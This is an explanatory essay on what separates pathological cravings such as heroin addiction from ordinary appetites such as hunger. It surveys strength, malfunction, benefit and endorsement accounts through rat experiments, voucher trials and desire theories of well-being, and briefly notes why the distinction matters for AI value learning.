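# Pathological desires: telling cravings like heroin's from ordinary appetites

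## What separates heroin craving from ordinary appetite

Some desires look more like disorders than guides to what is good for the people who have them. The standard example is the craving for an addictive drug such as heroin. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists often call such desires pathological, but they disagree about what makes them so. Candidates include the desire's strength, a fault in the brain that produces it, how little the person gains from satisfying it, its tendency to keep itself going, and the person's own rejection of it. The question is old in ethics and medicine, and it now has practical importance for researchers who want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to learn what people value by watching how they behave.

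In *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, Holton and Berridge (2013), a philosopher and a neuroscientist, report that alcohol and heroin addicts often relapse long after withdrawal is over, and that some relapse while seeing nothing good in the drug at all. In a hypothetical case, a man who has used heroin for six years went through withdrawal in the spring and is no longer ill without the drug. He passes the street where he used to buy it and wants it so badly that he can think of little else, though he does not expect to enjoy it much. His wife has moved out because of the drug and his employer has given him a last warning. He buys the heroin even though he knows that using again will probably end both his marriage and his job.

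A woman who has not eaten for three days can want bread as intensely as a man addicted to heroin wants the drug. Like him, she can think of little else, would give up most of what she owns, and might steal. Yet hardly anyone would say something is wrong with her desire.

One difference is that eating ends hunger, while taking a drug may not end the craving for it. Quinn Gibson (2025), in the Blog of the APA's *Reconciling the Manifest and Scientific Images of Addiction*, points out that even a favourite greasy dish can look repellent straight after a large meal, whereas addicts often report that they can never get enough. He argues that reminders of the drug set off the craving, so it keeps returning while they are present. But the contrast is imperfect, since Gibson grants that during heavy use a drug craving comes and goes at regular intervals, much as hunger does. Like a craving, hunger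 can also persist despite good reasons not to satisfy it, as it does in someone fasting for a medical test.

### The basic terms

Broadly, a desire is any state that inclines a person to bring something about. An *appetite* is a recurring bodily desire, such as hunger or thirst, that normally fades once the person satisfies it. A *craving* is an intense, felt desire for a particular thing. Cues such as a street, a smell, or a friend who used to share the drug often set it off. Neither term implies that a desire is healthy or unhealthy. A pregnant woman may crave pickles, and an appetite can lead someone to eat badly for years.

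*Wanting* is being moved to get something, whether or not one enjoys it or judges it good. *Liking* is the pleasure of having it. The two usually occur together in ordinary life, but experimenters can measure them separately. Gibson describes experiments in which rats learned to connect both a sound and a lever with sugar, so that hearing the sound tended to make them press the lever. After a dose of amphetamine, which increases signalling by the brain chemical dopamine, the rats pressed up to three times as much when the sound came on. Rats whose course of amphetamine had ended weeks earlier behaved almost the same way. Neither group showed more liking for the sugar, which the researchers judged from the rats' faces and mouth movements as they tasted it. Robinson and Berridge, in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 years on*, accordingly define "liking" as an objective reaction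 to something pleasant, so it does not depend on what the subject reports.

Rats working for sugar are quite different from a man buying heroin, so human testimony helps a little. In *The Hijacked Brain* (1998), an American television documentary presented by Bill Moyers, a former user of cocaine and crystal meth named Hal Dunning recalled that the drug was exciting at first, but that he later took it to get out of bed and go to work. His account supports the claim that pleasure can fade while use continues. However, he was still getting something he needed from the drug, so his account does not show that people can want a drug that gives them nothing. He also used stimulants rather than heroin.

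*Endorsement* means wanting, on reflection, to have a desire and to be moved by it. The man in the example does not endorse his craving and would get rid of it if he could. The starving woman presumably wishes she were not starving, but given that she is, she does not object to a desire that makes her look for food.

These distinctions matter for *value learning*, in which an AI system infers what people value from their choices, words or reactions and acts on the result. Suppose such a system observes the man for a year and records that he gave up wages, sleep and a marriage for heroin. If it counts every strong desire as a value, it will rank heroin above all three and help him get it more reliably. Yet he says he wants to stop. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, notes that continued use despite a stated wish to stop is one of the most common popular descriptions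 of addiction. Always trusting words over actions would also fail, because people sometimes say they intend to give up things they value. And a system that discounted all intense desires as a precaution would leave the woman without bread.

### What a good characterisation has to do

A useful account of pathological desire must classify the clear cases correctly, using criteria that don't presuppose which desires are pathological and that people can observe or ask about.

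An account of addiction based on inelastic demand fails the test of clear cases. In economics, demand for a good is inelastic when people go on buying nearly as much of it as the price rises. Researchers have proposed that demand for addictive drugs is inelastic, and an advantage of this proposal is that demand can be measured, in money for people and in lever presses for animals. But as Redish observes, demand for oxygen is also inelastic, though nobody is addicted to it.

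One could repair the measure by saying, roughly as Redish does, that an addict's consumption falls less than it *should* as the price rises. But this works only if we already know how much heroin, or oxygen, a person ought to be willing to pay for, which is what the measure was supposed to determine. Holton and Berridge notice the same problem with the claim that drugs give "disproportionate" pleasure, because anyone who thinks there are no rational limits on what may please a person will struggle to say what the pleasure is out of proportion to.

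The demand for something observable rules out appeals to a person's "true self" unless they come with a question to ask the person or a sign to look for. Brain scans are one possible sign. Alan Leshner, a former director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), conceded in *Addiction Is a Brain Disease*, an essay published in Issues in Science and Technology around 2000, that no clear biological or behavioural marker yet showed when voluntary use had become addiction. His successor, Nora Volkow, was more confident about scans, recalling in Scientific American's *What Does It Mean When We Call Addiction a Brain Disorder?* that in some early studies one could tell from the images alone which people were addicted. But even a scan that reliably identified addicted people would not show which of their desires were pathological. A man who craves heroin may also love his children, and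 a value learner has to treat those two desires differently.

### Five candidate marks and ten cases

Five marks have serious claims to be what sets heroin craving apart.

- Strength: the desire is so powerful that the person cannot resist it, or can do so only with great difficulty, though even heavy smokers manage to wait until a flight lands.
- Malfunction: the desire comes from a mechanism in the brain or mind that is not working as it evolved to work.
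- Disproportion: the desire is stronger than its benefits warrant, on a stated measure of both, where a benefit is whatever satisfying the desire contributes to the person's good.
- Self-perpetuation: the desire causes its own continuation or growth, usually because the person acts on it.
- Rejection: the person, on reflection, does not want to have the desire or to be moved by it.

The man in the opening example plausibly shows every one of these marks except outright irresistibility, so he is a poor test of which ones matter. The table below covers cases that have some of the marks without the others. Its verdicts are the ones most people would give before they had any theory, with disagreements noted.

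| Case | Usual verdict | What makes it a useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger in a famine | Ordinary | It can be as strong as any craving |
| Love of one's child | Ordinary | Parents give up money, sleep and safety for it |
| Grief for the dead | Ordinary | It includes a longing that nothing can satisfy |
| A poet who keeps writing under persecution | Ordinary, even admirable | The cost is ruinous and the poet knows it |
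| Morning coffee | Ordinary | It involves a drug, a daily cue and some dependence |
| An acquired taste for music | Ordinary | Listening makes the desire to listen grow |
| Opioids for acute pain | Ordinary | The drug is of heroin's type and the benefit is plain |
| Compulsive phone checking | Disputed | The urge is mild and frequent, and no drug is involved |
| Heroin taken by an unwilling addict | Pathological | This is the standard case |
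| Heroin taken by a willing addict | Disputed | The craving is similar but the person does not object to it |

Anyone who defines addiction as persistence despite severe consequences has to explain why the poet Osip Mandelstam, whom Redish cites for continuing to write after Stalin had punished him for his verse, is not an addict. People who doubt that addiction is a brain disorder often cite love. Volkow rejects their conclusion but accepts that people in love, whether with a partner or a child, may neglect other healthy aims, endure hardship and break the law. Leshner notes that morphine is both highly addictive and an excellent treatment for pain, so whether a desire for it is pathological cannot depend on the chemical alone. Holton and Berridge list caffeine among the drugs that act on the dopamine system, yet few people regard a morning cup of coffee as a sickness.

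The cases at the end of the table are harder to use as tests. If an account classes the willing addict's craving as ordinary, some readers will think this refutes the account, while others will consider it a discovery. The unwilling addict and the starving woman are better tests, because an account that misclassifies either of them fails on any view.

### The hijacking picture

The best-known account of what separates heroin craving from ordinary appetite is that addictive drugs hijack the brain. The idea that a desire can take control of a person is much older than neuroscience. Glackin, in *Philosophical Issues in the Addictions*, traces it to Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates describes a "master passion" that drives a man to spend his parents' money and then to commit burglary and temple robbery, as his old beliefs about honour lose their hold. Augustine wrote of his sexual desires that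 an enemy held his will captive, as lust grew into habit and habit into necessity. In the modern version a chemical takes over a brain circuit, whereas Plato blamed a passion and Augustine the sinner's own will, hardened by habit.

That version took shape in the late 1990s. In October 1997 *Science* published an article by Leshner arguing that addiction is a brain disease closely tied to behaviour and to cues from the social environment, as NIDA's *Understanding Addiction as a Brain Disease* (1997) reported. *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective* (Nesse and Berridge, 1997), published in *Science* the same month, argued that drugs that induce good feelings send a false signal of a benefit to survival or reproduction, and that this signal "hijacks" the mechanisms of liking and wanting. In Moyers's documentary, broadcast on 29 March 1998, Steven Hyman, then head of the US National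 Institute of Mental Health, said of the brain's reward circuitry, "This has been hijacked." Lewis (2017), in *Addiction and the Brain*, credits Moyers with the phrase "hijacked the brain". He may be right about those exact words, but the metaphor was in print about six months before the broadcast.

Government scientists adopted the hijacking metaphor. Leshner wrote that it is "as if drugs have highjacked" the circuits that control motivation, so that drug use becomes the person's top or only priority. In 2018 Volkow still called the metaphor "pretty apt".

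The metaphor rests on an argument about evolution, which Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013) describe and dispute in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of 'pesticides'*. The argument is that the mesolimbic dopamine system, a pathway deep in the brain that is central to learning about rewards, evolved because it led animals towards things that helped them survive and reproduce, such as sugar. It did not evolve to respond to drugs, because drugs brought no such advantage and repeated use of them is new in evolutionary terms. One neuroscientist quoted in the paper ties addiction to the control of fire, the hypodermic syringe, and the cork and bottle. On this view, food activates the system as evolution shaped it to, while heroin triggers the same response without helping the animal survive or reproduce.

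Scientists use the word in different ways. Some have meant that drugs take over the brain's pleasure circuits, giving far more pleasure than food or sex can, so that the user learns a very strong desire for them. Others say the drug distorts learning by repeatedly sending the signal that normally marks a reward as better than expected, so the brain's estimate of the drug's value keeps climbing. Holton and Berridge say the drug distorts wanting, intensifying it whether or not the person likes the result or believes it will be good. In the documentary, Hyman stresses dependence, in which the brain has adapted to the drug until it cannot work normally without it.

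*A history of addiction through the six editions of Kandel's Principles* (2026), which reviews how a standard neuroscience textbook has treated addiction, describes research into whether compulsive gambling, shopping, video gaming and overeating involve brain changes like those in drug addiction. Gambling puts no foreign chemical into the brain, but the review mentions that some people's reward pathways may respond too strongly to ordinary activities. If so, the fault would be one of degree, because the system is responding to the kind of thing it evolved for.

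## Strength: whether addictive cravings are irresistible

If drugs hijack the brain, we would expect heroin cravings to be stronger than any ordinary desire, and perhaps too strong for anyone to resist. But people mean at least four things when they call a desire strong.

- Felt intensity is how urgent the desire feels. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for a rating.
- Hold on attention is how firmly the desire keeps a person's thoughts on its object.
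- Price is what a person or animal will give up for the object, in money, effort, pain or risk.
- Winning is how often the person acts on the desire when it conflicts with others.

A smoker might spend a thousand pounds and a week's holiday on visiting her daughter, a ten-hour flight away, yet hardly think about her after take-off. As the plane descends, she wants a cigarette badly and can think of little else, but she does not light one in the cabin, and she would pay only a few pounds for one. Her desire for a cigarette is stronger than her desire to see her daughter if strength means how intense a desire feels or how much it holds her attention, but not if it means how much she would give up to satisfy it or whether she acts on it.

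The flight example resembles a real study. *Craving for drugs* (Pickard 2024) describes how smokers on both short and long flights began to crave only near the end, when they expected to smoke soon. Their cravings were about equally strong, although some had gone without for much longer. People can also make an effort to get a drug without feeling its effects. *Addictive actions* (Henden 2013) cites an experiment in which former addicts gave themselves injections of morphine or cocaine more often than injections of a placebo, even though the drug doses were too weak to feel.

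### The keg of rum

The belief that heavy drinkers cannot help drinking is fairly recent. Levine, quoted in a University of Essex green paper on addiction, found that American colonists in the seventeenth century and most of the eighteenth assumed people got drunk because they wanted to. In 1812 the American physician Benjamin Rush reported a drinker's claim that he could not keep away from a keg of rum even if a cannon were constantly firing between him and it. The psychologist William James repeated the claim in 1890 and wrote that normal people can form no idea of how strong such cravings are. Holton and Berridge say only that James "apparently" quoted an alcoholic, but Rush had reported the story almost eighty years earlier.

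People also infer irresistibility from the harm addicts do to themselves. Science Trends' *Is Addictive Behavior Compulsive?* sets out the argument: repeated drug use causes harm, addicts know this and continue, no rational person would choose to live that way, and so something must compel them. The last step does not follow, because people can choose irrationally without being compelled, and some, like the poet Mandelstam, knowingly accept ruin for something they think worth it.

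In his 1999 essay "Disordered Appetites", the philosopher Gary Watson doubted that any desire is irresistible. As Pickard summarises his argument, you show that you cannot move a slab of stone by pushing it with all your might and failing. To show that a desire is irresistible, you would likewise have to resist it with all your might and still act on it. But nobody can resist their own desire with all their might, because part of them wants what the desire is for and works against the effort. Watson suggested calling a desire compulsive when it would be unreasonable to expect even a strong-willed person to resist it.

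Pickard ends up sharing Watson's doubt, but she thinks his test excludes too much. A rat cannot try to resist its desires, because it has no attitudes towards them. Yet if a desire can be like water bursting a dam, a rat should be able to have one. She therefore defines irresistibility by two conditions that apply to both rats and people. The behaviour must be inflexible, so that drug use continues no matter what, and a desire must explain why it is inflexible. The second condition excludes reflexes such as the knee jerk, which are inflexible but not driven by desire.

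### Rats alone with cocaine, and rats with a choice

Rats once seemed to meet both conditions. Bozarth and Wise (1985) gave rats unlimited access to a lever that delivered cocaine into a vein. The rats pressed it repeatedly and went without food and water. According to Pickard, 90% died within three weeks, presumably from exhaustion, starvation and dehydration. She notes that the finding does not apply to heroin.

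The rats may have been acting from habit rather than desire, and psychologists use a devaluation test to tell the two apart. They first train a rat to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they make the food less valuable to the rat by letting it eat its fill or pairing the food with an injection that causes nausea. They return the rat to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so only earlier learning can guide the rat. If it presses less than rats whose food kept its value, it had been pressing to get the food, and its behaviour was goal-directed. If it presses just as much, psychologists conclude that a cue such as a light triggers the pressing directly, which they call a habit.

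When rats work for food, their behavior is goal-directed at first and becomes habitual with long training. If the rats in the 1985 experiment had reached that stage, their deaths would be evidence of a persistent habit, not of the strength of a desire.

Human drug use fits the habit description less well, though people do some things from habit. In one field experiment, habitual popcorn eaters at the cinema ate stale popcorn almost as readily as fresh, so long as they used their usual hand. But buying heroin takes planning, and someone whose dealer has moved will look for another. Pickard also draws on reviews by the psychologist Lee Hogarth, who found that in most laboratory studies addicted people were no less sensitive to devaluation than others. In the few studies where they were less sensitive, they also knew less about which action earned which reward, so inattention or impaired thinking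 could explain the result.

The other weakness of the early experiments is that they gave rats little else to do. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. Taking one meant forgoing the other, and 94 per cent preferred the sweet water. Saccharin is an unnatural reward because it has no calories, but the rats showed the same preference for ordinary sugar. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* explains that the rats showed the increased movement that repeated doses of cocaine produce, so the drug was certainly having an effect.

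*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* describes a related experiment that used the number of responses required for each reward to measure the difference. Researchers required 11 rats to make two responses for cocaine and gradually raised the number required for sweet water, up to 16 times as many. They looked for the point at which a rat chose the two rewards equally often, which gives the value of one in terms of the other.

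These results are evidence that drug-taking depends on what else is available and how soon it comes. They do not show that cocaine is a weak reward in general. Sweet water reaches a rat's tongue within seconds, whereas intravenous cocaine takes tens of seconds to have its full effect, and rats dislike waiting. Pickard mentions a later study in which delaying both rewards moved the rats' choices towards the drug. The order of the rewards also differs on other measures. The review *Sugar addiction* concludes that rodents' motivation for sugar looks weaker than their motivation for cocaine or heroin, although it includes a study in which some worked harder for saccharin than for cocaine.

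In 2018, Venniro and colleagues offered rats the company of another rat, instead of sweet water, as the alternative to a drug. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* describes how the rats first lived in pairs, and one of each pair learned to work for both a drug and access to a social partner. According to Pickard, almost every rat chose company, whatever the drug, the dose or the time since the last dose, and even if it scored high on a version of the psychiatric criteria for addiction. The rats had not been deprived of company beforehand. They switched to the drug only when company came with a moderate or strong electric shock to the feet, or after a long delay.

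Pickard concludes that the rats in the 1985 experiment kept taking cocaine until they died because they were alone for weeks in bare cages, with nothing better to do. That cannot be the whole explanation, since they passed up food and water. But cocaine suppresses hunger and thirst, so food and water may have lost much of their appeal. As Pickard acknowledges, we also cannot tell from the choice experiments whether the rats wanted sweet water more than the drug or had formed a stronger habit of pressing its lever. On either interpretation, the rats do not always take the drug, so her condition of inflexibility is not met.

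### People with a reason to stop

The closest human equivalent of these experiments is contingency management, a treatment that rewards people for staying off drugs. Henden describes a programme, reported by the psychologist Gene Heyman, in which cocaine addicts received counselling, plus a voucher for each clean urine test. They could trade the vouchers for modest goods such as cinema passes and sports equipment. The vouchers grew in value with each week of abstinence and fell back to their lowest value after a positive test. In one of the early trials, about 70% of the voucher group stayed abstinent for the first five weeks, against fewer than 20% of those in traditional counselling. Another comparison group, which received vouchers whether or not they had used cocaine, did worse than the group that had to earn them, so the gifts alone did not explain the result. In a later study, the share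 of voucher patients who were drug-free rose from 60% to almost 80% over the year after the vouchers stopped.

It seems unlikely that a cinema pass outweighs cocaine for someone who has already lost a job over the drug. Pickard suggests that small rewards work by getting people to stop and deliberate, which gives their long-term interests more influence. If so, what someone will give up for a drug can vary, and the same person may lose a career to cocaine over several years yet turn it down one afternoon for a ticket.

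*Addiction, Compulsion, and Persistent Temptation* (Noggle 2016) reports several studies, also collected by Heyman, of addicted airline pilots and doctors who would lose their jobs if they tested positive for drugs. Between 80 and 90% abstained. Heyman takes this to show that addicts comply when the consequences are immediate and obvious. Noggle is more impressed by the 10 to 20% who kept using, even though they had spent years building the careers they were risking. We would expect to find such people if some addiction is compulsive. Still, the figures don't establish whether they could have abstained. Pilots and doctors also have more to lose than most addicted people, so the high success rate may not hold for others.

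Ratings and brain scans don't show that addictive cravings are extraordinarily strong either. In one study that Pickard cites, cocaine-addicted people rated food and sex as more desirable than drugs in general, though they reversed the order when they imagined being under the influence. In another, Koban and colleagues found a pattern of brain activity that predicts how strong people say their cravings are. The pattern's response to drug cues distinguished drug users from non-users. But the users' response to drugs looked the same as healthy people's response to food, so the groups differed in what triggered the craving rather than in the craving itself.

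Pickard also uses a thought experiment to argue that behaviour explained by a desire cannot be completely inflexible. An alcoholic is about to drink a glass of vodka when the bartender, whom he trusts, tells him that it contains poison and no vodka. His craving continues, but he puts the glass down because he no longer believes that drinking would satisfy it. If there were instead a one in ten chance that the glass contained poison, or if one part in ten of the drink were poison, enough to make him ill, some people would drink and others would not. Pickard expects that everyone would drink if the danger were small enough and that no one would if it were great enough. She reasons that people act on a desire only together with beliefs about how to satisfy it and what will happen if they do, so their behaviour should change when those beliefs change.

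The glass of pure poison is the least helpful of these examples, because once the man knows it contains no vodka, he has nothing to resist. A better test is a drink that would satisfy the craving but bring terrible harm, as in Rush's story of the cannon. Pickard predicts that Rush's drinker would stop, though he said he would not. Her prediction is plausible, and the evidence from pilots and doctors supports it for most people, but no argument about the nature of desire can guarantee that it holds for everyone.

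Pickard accepts that the alcoholic will probably go to another bar, and that many people who try to abstain eventually use again, but she denies that the craving must have become irresistible. She prefers the philosopher Chandra Sripada's explanation that self-control requires noticing, attending and reasoning, any of which can go wrong by chance. Someone who could resist any single craving may therefore still use if cravings are frequent. Suppose a person resists 99% of cravings, and each craving carries the same independent risk. With ten cravings a day, the chance of getting through thirty days without using is 0.99^300, or about 5%. With one a day, it is about 74%.

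### Strong appetites and the attempts to keep a difference

Some philosophers conclude that addictive desires are not special. In *Addiction and Autonomy*, Foddy and Savulescu (2006) argued that heroin addicts who are sober can consent, like anyone else, to research in which doctors give them heroin. They held that an outside force makes a choice non-autonomous only if it is irresistible, and that heroin is not irresistible. In their view, the desire for a drug is a "strong regular appetitive desire". In *A Liberal Account of Addiction* (2010), they also challenged the claim that addiction reduces self-control. In *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction*, Savulescu (2010) accepts that addicts may act imprudently and control themselves poorly, but he considers these ordinary human failings rather than diseases. He lists sugar, sex and the internet beside heroin as things people become addicted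 to, and says that heroin may simply activate the brain's reward system more powerfully than sugar does.

The choice experiments and the voucher trials favour this liberal account over the irresistible craving in the keg of rum example. *The Addict in Us all* partly supports it too, arguing that everyone has desires that persist despite a belief that their objects are worthless or harmful, and that addiction is an extreme example. *Pleasure and Addiction* raises the objection that addicts' dissatisfaction and repeated failures to quit suggest that something has gone wrong in how their values guide what they do. Foddy and Savulescu reply that people often make choices they regret, sometimes repeatedly, and that nobody usually questions their autonomy because of it.

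The liberal account has more trouble explaining why food and heroin seem so different. In *Savulescu and Foddy* (2020), an online discussion from the University at Buffalo, Stephen Kershnar imagines a healthy person who wants water, food and sleep as often and as intensely as an addict wants heroin, and with as little control. We would not call that person addicted. He also imagines a highly disciplined Spartan who desires heroin as strongly as any addict but never takes it. The Spartan does not seem to be addicted either, though Kershnar is less sure about this case. Foddy and Savulescu can accept that the desires are equally strong and deny that either is a disease. But their account addresses when someone can consent, and leaves open which desires are a good guide to what benefits that person.

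Noggle thinks that addicts often differ from other people in having a temptation that doesn't go away. Most temptations to do something disastrous disappear without a struggle. He describes working at home with half a bottle of whiskey nearby, two hours before he has to drive to collect his children. He likes whiskey, but at that moment he has no desire to get drunk, so he has nothing to resist. Someone who wants a doughnut will likewise stop wanting it on learning that it contains rat droppings. Noggle calls this automatic process quashing, and he argues that it is often impaired in addiction. A person whose quashing is impaired can resist the drug while a police officer is near, but the temptation remains and becomes harder to resist the longer it lasts. We can call part of what he describes *insulation*, a desire's failure to weaken when the person comes to believe that acting on it is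 bad.

Noggle calls his evidence circumstantial. His best human evidence is a study of alcoholics taking disulfiram, a drug that causes severe nausea if one drinks. They knew that alcohol would make them ill at once, but their urge to drink right away did not decrease. He also cites studies in which some rats kept seeking a drug despite punishment without becoming much more motivated to get it. Addicts often do badly on laboratory tasks that require them to hold back a learned response, but Noggle admits that these tasks cannot show whether addicts have trouble quashing a motive or deliberately resisting it.

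Henden goes further, arguing that the strength of a desire is not what makes an action compulsive. He compares a heroin addict with someone who is merely trying heroin, when both have decided it would be better to abstain. We criticise the addict less, he says, because we assume that abstaining is much harder for her. He defines a compulsive action as part of a regular pattern of behaviour driven by an inclination, often in response to cues. The person would continue even if she had no desire for the drug, judged that she should stop, and sincerely tried hard enough that a normal person with *equally strong* desires and inclinations would succeed. She may still be able to stop by trying harder than that.

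This definition fails if an inclination's strength is measured by whether the person acts on it. Suppose the addict and a normal person make the same effort to resist, and only the addict takes the drug. By that measure her inclination was stronger, so the two were never equal. Henden needs a different measure, such as how intense the inclination feels or how strongly it holds the person's attention. He must also explain how a flexible search for drugs can be part of a habit. He answers that the habit may supply only the general aim of taking drugs now, while the person works out how to do it. This is compatible with the evidence that drug use is mostly goal-directed, but it makes the habit harder to detect, because the devaluation test is designed to detect automatic actions rather than automatic aims.

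### Hunger in a famine

The starving woman from the earlier example scores high on all four measures, at least if hunger drives her to act dishonestly. Her hunger is not irresistible in Pickard's sense. Like the alcoholic with the vodka, she would refuse a loaf that she knew would kill her, though she might risk one with a small chance of making her ill. By Watson's standard her hunger may even count as compulsive, since we could hardly expect a strong-willed person to sit beside bread and starve.

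Her hunger can also survive danger that Noggle expects to quash a temptation. If soldiers guard the grain store and shoot thieves, she may still want the grain even though she knows what will happen if she takes it. Noggle could reply that her quashing mechanism is working properly, because starvation threatens her life as much as the soldiers do. But then she differs from the addict in whether the mechanism is faulty, and the strength or duration of a desire can't show that. Henden's definition does better because it sets strength aside and compares her with people who are equally hungry, who would also fail if they made the same effort.

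Weak desires can also be suspect. A small fine might stop compulsive phone checking, so a rule that flagged only strong desires would miss it.

Measures of strength are still useful for prediction. How much a person gives up for a desire, and whether they act on it over competing desires, help distinguish a passing whim from a desire that will shape their life. How intense the desire feels and how much it occupies their attention show how unpleasant it may be to go without. None of these measures separates the starving woman from the man who buys heroin. She may give up as much as he does, but the bread keeps her alive, whereas he does not even expect much pleasure from the drug.

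## Benefit: whether satisfying a desire is itself good for a person

The starving woman and the man who buys heroin may give up equally much for what they want, but it seems obvious that she benefits more. That judgment assumes that satisfying a strong desire can bring only a small benefit. This conflicts with a well-known view, the *desire theory* of well-being, which holds that what is good for a person in itself is getting what she wants. Chris Heathwood writes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most or all of the theory's supporters would agree that people benefit more from satisfying stronger desires. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* calls it plausible that the benefit is proportional to the desire's strength.

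If the benefit of satisfying a desire is proportional to the desire's strength, the ratio of benefit to strength is the same for every desire. Suppose the woman's hunger and the man's craving each have a strength of 10, and somebody else's wish for a cup of tea has a strength of 1. Satisfying them would bring benefits of 10, 10 and 1. No desire could be stronger than its benefit warrants, so disproportion could not be what is wrong with heroin craving.

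Desire theorists can still say that heroin is bad for the man, because it makes him lose a marriage and a job that he also wants. But on their view, the drug is then bad for him only because of what it leads to. If he could satisfy the same craving without losing anything else he wants, doing so would be as good for him as satisfying any other desire of that strength.

### A craving with no pleasure and no cost

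Parfit (1984) imagined a craving of this kind in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose you accept the desire theory, and Parfit tells you he will improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if it goes unsatisfied for an hour. Parfit gives you ample supplies, so this never happens. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life goes on as before.

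Parfit supposes that you would rather not become addicted and would always regret it afterwards, but that you would have only fairly weak reasons for this. The idea of depending on a drug might bother you, and carrying it around would be a minor nuisance. Your desires not to be addicted could be far weaker than your desire for the drug each morning.

Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 10 and the wish to be free of the addiction has a strength of 3. On what Parfit calls a *summative* theory, we add the strength of every satisfied desire and subtract the strength of every frustrated one. A year of daily injections adds 3,650. Even if we subtract the frustrated wish again each day, it takes away only 1,095, so the addiction leaves you 2,555 better off after one year and 25,550 better off after ten.

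A *global* theory counts only preferences about your whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. It counts your wish not to be an addict but not your desire for this morning's injection. It therefore leaves out the 3,650, and you are 1,095 worse off. Parfit argues that the morning desires can be left out because you already took them into account when you formed your preference about the addiction.

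His argument against summative theories has this structure:

1. On a summative theory, a change makes your life better if it adds more satisfied desire than frustrated desire, weighted by strength.
2. The drug gives you an extremely strong desire every day, and you satisfy it every day.
3. The only desires it frustrates are much weaker.
4. So on a summative theory, the drug makes your life better.
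5. The drug does not make your life better.
6. So summative theories are false.

The third premise is open to doubt because the sum depends on how we count time. Suppose we multiply strength by minutes. If the injection takes five minutes, the satisfied craving contributes 50 a day. If you wish to be free of the drug throughout sixteen waking hours, that wish subtracts 2,880, and the addiction is a net harm on the summative theory. If we count the wish only for the ten minutes a day when you think about it, it subtracts 30, and the addiction is a net benefit again. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, makes a related point about another of Parfit's examples, a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life barely worth living. A person who spent the endless life wishing for the fifty years instead would have a continuous frustration to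 subtract.

### Leaving some desires out

Parfit rejects the suggestion that a summative theory could exclude desires the person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain intensely desires not to be in that state. He would also prefer not to have this desire, since without it the state would not be painful. But if the desire did not count, great pain would not be bad for him. Preferring not to have a desire may matter in other ways, but it cannot by itself cancel the benefit of satisfying the desire.

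The global theory avoids this problem but has others. Heathwood objects that it is unclear which preferences are global. When you want this morning's injection, you presumably consider the injection as a whole, and it is part of your life, so this desire might count as global. Yet Parfit's youthful hope of becoming a philosopher was not about his whole life. Global preferences can also be unreasonable. Someone with a severe religious upbringing may wish to be rid of innocent pleasures that she has every day, and it is hard to see why that wish should outweigh her stronger desires for those pleasures.

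In the standard case, like that of the man in the opening example, the addict would prefer a life without heroin. A global theory therefore implies that taking it is bad for him, however strong his craving is. But it also implies that taking heroin is good for a willing addict who would prefer a life with the drug, whichever life he had.

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, keeps the summative theory and defends counting the desires people actually have. He values each satisfaction at the strength of the desire and each frustration at minus that strength. He also requires that the person still want the thing while getting it, so a purchase does the buyer no good if he no longer wants it when it arrives. He mainly defends the theory by separating what is bad in itself from what is bad overall. A thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river and becomes ill is better off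 over the next few minutes than if he had stayed thirsty, but he is worse off overall because the illness frustrates many of his other desires.

The same distinction fits the man in the opening example, who gets something good from heroin but loses far more. It does not help with the morning injections, which have no later bad effects. Heathwood sets that case aside in a footnote.

In later papers, Heathwood doubts that Parfit's drug case is even possible. You would have to want the injection very much, know that you were getting it, go on wanting it while you got it, and yet feel no pleasure. This conflicts with Parfit's own view that pleasures are experiences we want while we are having them. If the injections are pleasant, Heathwood sees little difference between giving you the drug and introducing you to morning coffee or a daily apple. He adds that the word "addiction" biases us, since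 a standard psychology textbook reserves it for conditions that cause distress or harm.

The experiments in which amphetamine made rats work harder for sugar without liking it more don't show that the case is possible. Heathwood's doubt is about wanting that continues while one is getting the thing, and pressing a lever is evidence that a rat wants sugar before it arrives.

### Being attracted and merely being moved

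Some desires may also move us without attracting us. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, borrows Justin Gosling's example of someone who longs for a country walk but goes instead, with a sinking heart, to comfort a depressed acquaintance. This person most wants to make the visit in the sense of freely choosing it, but in another sense does not want to make it at all. Heathwood calls desire in the first sense behavioural and measures its strength by what the person would choose. He calls desire in the second sense genuine attraction and measures it by how appealing or exciting the person finds the thing. He argues that satisfying a desire is good for someone only if the desire is a genuine attraction.

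Heathwood's clearest case of a merely behavioural desire is Warren Quinn's imaginary man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, without enthusiasm and for no further purpose. If your desire for the morning injections is like that, satisfying it does you no good on his view. If the injections attract you, he accepts that they benefit you, even if you wish you were not addicted. *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* proposes a variant on which a desire counts toward welfare if and only if, and because, something about its object appeals to the person.

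Heroin craving is hard to classify as either mere compulsion or genuine attraction. Heathwood notes that some addicts feel compelled to take a drug without any enthusiasm, but he counts a smoker's longing for a cigarette as genuine attraction. His smoker quits for a month and gets what he chooses every day, but he has a bad month because not smoking doesn't appeal to him. A man who can think of little but heroin seems to be attracted to it too, even if he expects little pleasure.

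Heathwood discusses a recovering heroin addict who has come to find the ritual of preparing and injecting the drug appealing in itself. He gives in, but this time the drug has no effect. Heathwood says the addict gets a small benefit from the ritual, but his desires for the high and for not giving in go unsatisfied, so the episode is probably bad for him on balance. The small benefit follows directly from the theory, because the ritual attracts him and he gets to perform it, though some readers will find this hard to accept.

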